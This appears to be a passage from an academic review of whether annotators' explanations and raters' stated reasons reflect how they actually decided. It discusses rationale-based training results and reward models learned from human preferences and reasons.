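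Annotators often meet some of these conditions. They usually highlight words while reading or just afterwards, with the text still in front of them. But a film review contains far more cues than a card. Ericsson and Simon also found that people report less about a process once repetition has made it automatic, so an annotator may report less on the thousandth review than on the tenth.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent philosophy article, replies that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may know that they felt each pair and found the last one softest, without knowing that its position made it feel softer. That seems right, and what the shopper knows would be enough for most NLP purposes, though not for finding out whether annotators are biased.

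Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet knew of no experimental programme then continuing its work. Tan claims only that reports on mental processes "can be highly inaccurate". The evidence supports this claim but doesn't show how often annotators' reports are inaccurate.

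### What explanations leave out

For the fourth step, Tan cites Keil and Lombrozo, who note that everyday explanations are incomplete. People don't start with axioms and list every deduction. This may be why some E-SNLI annotators merely repeated the sentence they were supposed to explain. But good explanations are incomplete too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to distrust one. Tan agrees that incomplete explanations can be very useful, and wants researchers to study what people leave out.

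Some explanations are missing because the knowledge is hard to put into words. Jansen and colleagues (2016), whose paper is in Tan's appendix, tried to write explanations for elementary science questions using sentences from study guides and dictionaries. They dropped about 18% of the questions because these needed spatial, mathematical or other abstract knowledge that did not fit into simple sentences.

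Omissions matter more for some uses of explanations than for others. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's spoken thoughts is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Highlights are similar. They show which words the annotator thought supported the label, but a word left unhighlighted may be either irrelevant or one the annotator thought redundant or too obvious to mention, like the album title in the FEVER example.

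The training method of Zaidan and colleagues assumes nothing about unhighlighted words, but a benchmark that lowers a model's score for each unhighlighted word it selects assumes that the annotator considered and rejected that word.

### Explaining a wrong label

Tan ends the argument with the observation that people can explain incorrect labels too, and takes this as a reason to be sceptical about using explanations for training or scoring. What follows from it is narrower than it sounds. Let $C$ mean that a label is correct and $E$ that the annotator offers an explanation for it. By Bayes' rule,

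$$\frac{P(C|E)}{P(\text{not } C|E)} = \frac{P(E|C)}{P(E|\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

If people explain wrong labels as readily as right ones, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose annotators get 90 of 100 labels right and explain all 100. The odds that a label is correct are 9 to 1 both before and after anyone sees its explanation. So the mere presence of an explanation is useless as a quality check, but it gives no reason to doubt the explanations of the 90 correct labels.

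An explanation of a wrong label can also accurately report why the annotator chose it. Suppose an annotator reads the slang in "this film is sick" as an insult, labels the review "negative" and highlights "sick". The highlighted word doesn't justify the label, but it correctly identifies the source of the mistake, which would help a researcher looking for errors in a dataset.

In other cases the explanation can't be a true report. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly altered the outcome of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for them. Wang writes about language models that researchers use to account for human decisions, and separates predicting a decision, generating a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account reflects what produced the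 decision. A model could do the first two well and still be wrong about why the person made that choice.

To get that evidence, Wang wants researchers to compare a model's account with weaker alternatives, such as one from a system that is told the choice and writes a reason for it. The observers in the job-applicant study provided a similar comparison, and researchers could do the same for annotators. They could show a second person the text and its label, ask for the reason, and compare it with the first annotator's. If the two reasons are equally good, the first may still be a sound reason for the label, but the researchers have no grounds to treat it as a record of how the annotator decided.

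## Training on explanations and on stated reasons for preferences, 2022 to 2026

An explanation can help a model learn the right label even if it doesn't accurately describe how the annotator decided. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested whether human rationales help models in this way. They posted the paper six months after the first version of Tan's position paper and published it in 2022.

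### Teaching a model to highlight

Their system has two parts, both built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The extractor reads the whole text and decides which words to keep. The predictor sees only those words and gives the label. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ell(\alpha_i,\hat{\alpha}_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the system gives the correct answer less probability. The first term compares the predicted label $\hat{y}$ with the human label $y$. The second compares the extractor's decision $\hat{\alpha}_i$ with the human highlight $\alpha_i$ for each of the $L$ words in the text, where $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the word is highlighted and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the highlights count. After training, the system highlights words itself, so it needs no human explanation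 for a new text.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Plain rationale training | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

On MultiRC and E-SNLI, plain rationale training left the system less accurate than an ordinary BERT model trained without the highlights, but on FEVER it improved accuracy by half a point.

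The MultiRC highlights contained useful information, since ordinary BERT answered 68% of the questions correctly from the full text and 74% when it saw only the sentences that people had highlighted. The hard part was teaching the extractor to find those sentences. Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the human rationales and found that the advantage over the full text lasted until about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. Missing a necessary word is therefore worse than including a useless one, but the plain penalty weights the two mistakes equally.

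They therefore tried raising the penalty for missing a highlighted word, making the extractor choose whole sentences, and letting the predictor see the full text with the chosen words tagged as important. The best version on MultiRC used all three changes and found 78% of the highlighted words, up from 53%. The gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant, but the gain on E-SNLI was not. The best version on each dataset was picked from 36 or 72, so its results may be slightly inflated. All three of these versions used the tags. Because a predictor that sees the full text can ignore the tagged words, those words are a weaker guide to what it used.

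A system could also find the right evidence and still choose the wrong label. One FEVER claim was that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The best system picked out the sentence that names Legendary's real owner, the Wanda Group, which the annotator had not highlighted, but it still labeled the claim "supports".

Showing the model only the human rationale instead of the full text raised its accuracy on MultiRC from 68% to 74%, but it made some answers worse. The model got 26% of items wrong from the rationale alone, and it would have got 27% of those right from the full text. Using rationales therefore introduced errors on about 0.26 × 0.27 = 7% of all items. Since accuracy still rose by 6 points, it must have corrected errors on about 13%.

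Carton and colleagues tried ignoring unhelpful rationales by dropping the highlight penalty whenever a human rationale led the predictor to the wrong label. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on E-SNLI. The extractor also got worse at reproducing the helpful rationales, possibly because it had less to learn from. This counts against Wiegreffe and Marasović's advice to avoid highlights with low sufficiency, at least for training.

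Another problem with E-SNLI was that BERT, after training on rationales as well as full texts, got nearly every label right from the rationales alone. Carton and colleagues thought this was probably leakage. The annotators' instructions depended on the label, so the pattern of highlighting can reveal the label whatever the words mean. A model that learns this pattern gains nothing on new texts, which come without highlights.

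### Reading an explanation or learning from it

Written explanations can give away the label even more easily. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, studied several datasets, including CoS-E, the commonsense explanations that Rajani and colleagues collected and others criticised as noisy. On CoS-E, T5, a small text-generating model, got 69.5% right when trained with the questions alone, 64.6% when it also had to write an explanation with its answer, and 87.8% when it received the human explanation with every question in both training and testing. On ECQA, which has longer explanations for similar questions, the figures were 57.2%, 51.3% and 98.9%.

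Yao and colleagues concluded that even explanations with a poor reputation can help, which is true for a model that reads them when it answers. But the annotators were justifying an answer they knew to be correct, so a model may do well just by working out which answer the explanation defends. The models do not seem to have learned much else. Models trained with explanations did worse than models trained without them when no explanation was provided, and they hardly improved with more training examples.

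Yao and colleagues also proposed a score for ranking explanation datasets. It adds the accuracy a model gains from having explanations in both training and testing to the change in accuracy when a model trained without explanations gets them only in testing. For CoS-E, this is (0.878 − 0.695) + (0.645 − 0.695) = 0.133. E-SNLI scored −0.157, mostly because explanations lowered the accuracy of the model trained without them. But T5 got 90.7% of E-SNLI right without explanations, so the first term could not exceed 0.093. Like raw sufficiency, the score depends partly on the model's baseline accuracy.

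Kamp and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which models had rationales only during training. They added a penalty that pushes a model's attention towards the highlighted words. Each of their four small models improved on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks. BERT clearly improved at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training texts. Its F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 14% on these topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models did not improve on the new topics.

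In eight of the 14 tasks, the "rationales" were existing tags for names or types of phrase, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human reasons than the number of tasks suggests. In the hate speech task, several people had highlighted each text, and models mostly learned more from the words highlighted by anyone than from only those highlighted by everyone. This fits the earlier finding that missing words do more damage than extra ones.

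### Human and model-written explanations

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model-written explanations for training small classifiers. It tests them on 840 items from E-SNLI and on HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims with medical evidence. On E-SNLI, human explanations raised accuracy by 29 points and the best model-written ones by 19. On HealthFC, human explanations added about 3 points and the best model-written ones 7.

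Larger models were given explanations without being trained on them, and this did not always help. On E-SNLI, human explanations raised the models' accuracy by about 15 points, while every set of model-written explanations lowered it. On HealthFC, human explanations lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average.

The comparison on E-SNLI was not quite even, because Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label, while the human-written explanation they give as typical of E-SNLI, "The person is standing, therefore they cannot be sitting", almost states that the pair is a contradiction. They also point out that the datasets contain different kinds of explanation, and cite Tan on the complications this brings. E-SNLI's explanations set out reasoning, which is close to what Tan calls proximal mechanism, while HealthFC's summarise what medical studies found, which is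 closer to what he calls evidence.

In a later experiment, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*) avoided giving away the answer by putting explanations only in six worked examples at the start of the prompt, not with the question the models were answering. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models.

| Explanations in the six examples | ECQA | E-SNLI |
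|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Written by people | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0% | 60.8% |

Human explanations made almost no difference under these conditions. Swapping them between examples changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on ECQA but lowered it by 10.6 points on E-SNLI, so the models were using the content of the explanations on E-SNLI.

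Explanations by o3-mini helped far more on two tasks that had no human explanations for comparison. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at spotting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions. But the models reached 75.2% and 80.6% on these tasks without any examples when prompted to reason step by step, so much of the gain may have come from writing out the reasoning before answering. All four models are also well behind the best models of 2026.

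### What raters say they want and what they reward

The questions in Tan's paper also apply to learning from human feedback, which the paper does not discuss. In this method, developers train a model on people's ratings, comparisons or comments about its outputs. A developer who collects reasons for preferences needs to know what question the raters answered, what kind of reason they gave, and whether that reason matches what drove their choice.

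In a common method, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to give each response a score $R$, so that the difference between scores predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the main model to produce responses that score highly. The raters' choices are labels without explanations. *R-Align*, a 2026 paper on reward models, warns that such models may give too much weight to length or formatting and too little to substance.

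*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the qualities people say they value with the ones they reward when scoring chatbot answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held conversations in which up to four chatbots answered the same opening prompt, and scored each answer out of 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

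Among answers to the same prompt, length, which the survey had not asked about, was the strongest predictor of a high score. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, after controlling for other features of the text and for which model wrote it. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points, and in cautious phrases with 0.05 more, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

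People may still have some idea what they want. Chen and colleagues tested whether those who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. One standard deviation more of the feature earned 0.09 extra points from people who rated the quality one standard deviation more important, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they instead measured each quality by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the figure was 0.85. On average, people favoured models that others found strong on the qualities they cared about. Some of this reflected how good the models were in general, but the figure was still 0.29 after the researchers accounted for that.

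After each conversation, participants also reported how much each quality influenced their choice. These reports closely matched how well they thought the answer did on that quality, and had little to do with the measured features of the text. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual to people. Someone might truthfully say that they chose an answer because it seemed informative, without knowing that its length made it seem so. This evidence is only correlational, and participants gave their reasons and their opinions of the answer together, which may have made the two agree more.

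Comments about something concrete were more informative. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations.

The comments had little practical value, though. When Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person would score higher, a model that did not account for individual differences was right 65.8% of the time. Adding comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding stated priorities did not detectably improve it. Using a better model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points. The median participant had only six conversations, which is little data for learning a person's tastes.

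In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found that correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors of people's choices between models' step-by-step answers. They define a plausible explanation as one that sounds right "regardless of truth", so a reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour explanations that are merely convincing. The ranking of qualities is tentative because the scores came mainly from other language models, and three of the researchers scored only a small sample.

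### Training a reward model on reasons

Other researchers have trained reward models on the reasons themselves. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which experts explained why they preferred one response to another. The researchers used GPT-5 to split each explanation into a "ground truth checklist" of separate points, then trained a reward model that lists its reasons before it chooses. The training reward multiplies a score for matching the expert's choice by a score for matching the expert's reasons, so a correct choice with none of those reasons gets a reward of zero.

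One prompt asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four, including that the other response broke the length limit. The reasons from o3-mini, which included the appeal of the emoji, matched none of the expert's.

Training on reasons as well as choices beat training on choices alone by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. This is good evidence that experts' reasons can be useful in training, but it doesn't show that the experts gave every good reason. The best existing models matched only about 40% of the experts' points, and the measure does not distinguish a bad reason from a good one that the expert left out. For a second test set, on creative writing, Wang and colleagues removed the items on which annotators disagreed, which cut it from 350 items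 to 207.

Researchers have also used reasons to train robots and other agents. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) makes people's safety justifications part of the preference label. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasons separate from the preference label. Its dataset has 350 comparisons between routes that a simulated robot took around obstacles. Each comparison has a preferred route and tags for the reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags.

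Some versions also had a regularisation term, which requires no human reasons and discourages rewards that are very large or that change sharply from one moment to the next. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its routes without knowing which version had produced them. The weight is how much the learned reward counted alongside the robot's ordinary task reward.

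| What the reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The results seem to support using reasons less strongly than Nayak and colleagues conclude, though they grant that regularisation is a strong alternative. Adding reasons to choices alone helped, but regularisation helped more and required no extra input from the raters. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and left people's preferences about the same. The full version kept the robot slightly further from obstacles at both weights, which could be a real effect of the tags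 about safe clearance.

The tags might also have acted as regularisation by giving a small network a second task to learn. Researchers could check this by shuffling the tags among the comparisons before training. If the shuffled tags helped just as much, the gain could not have come from the raters' reasons.
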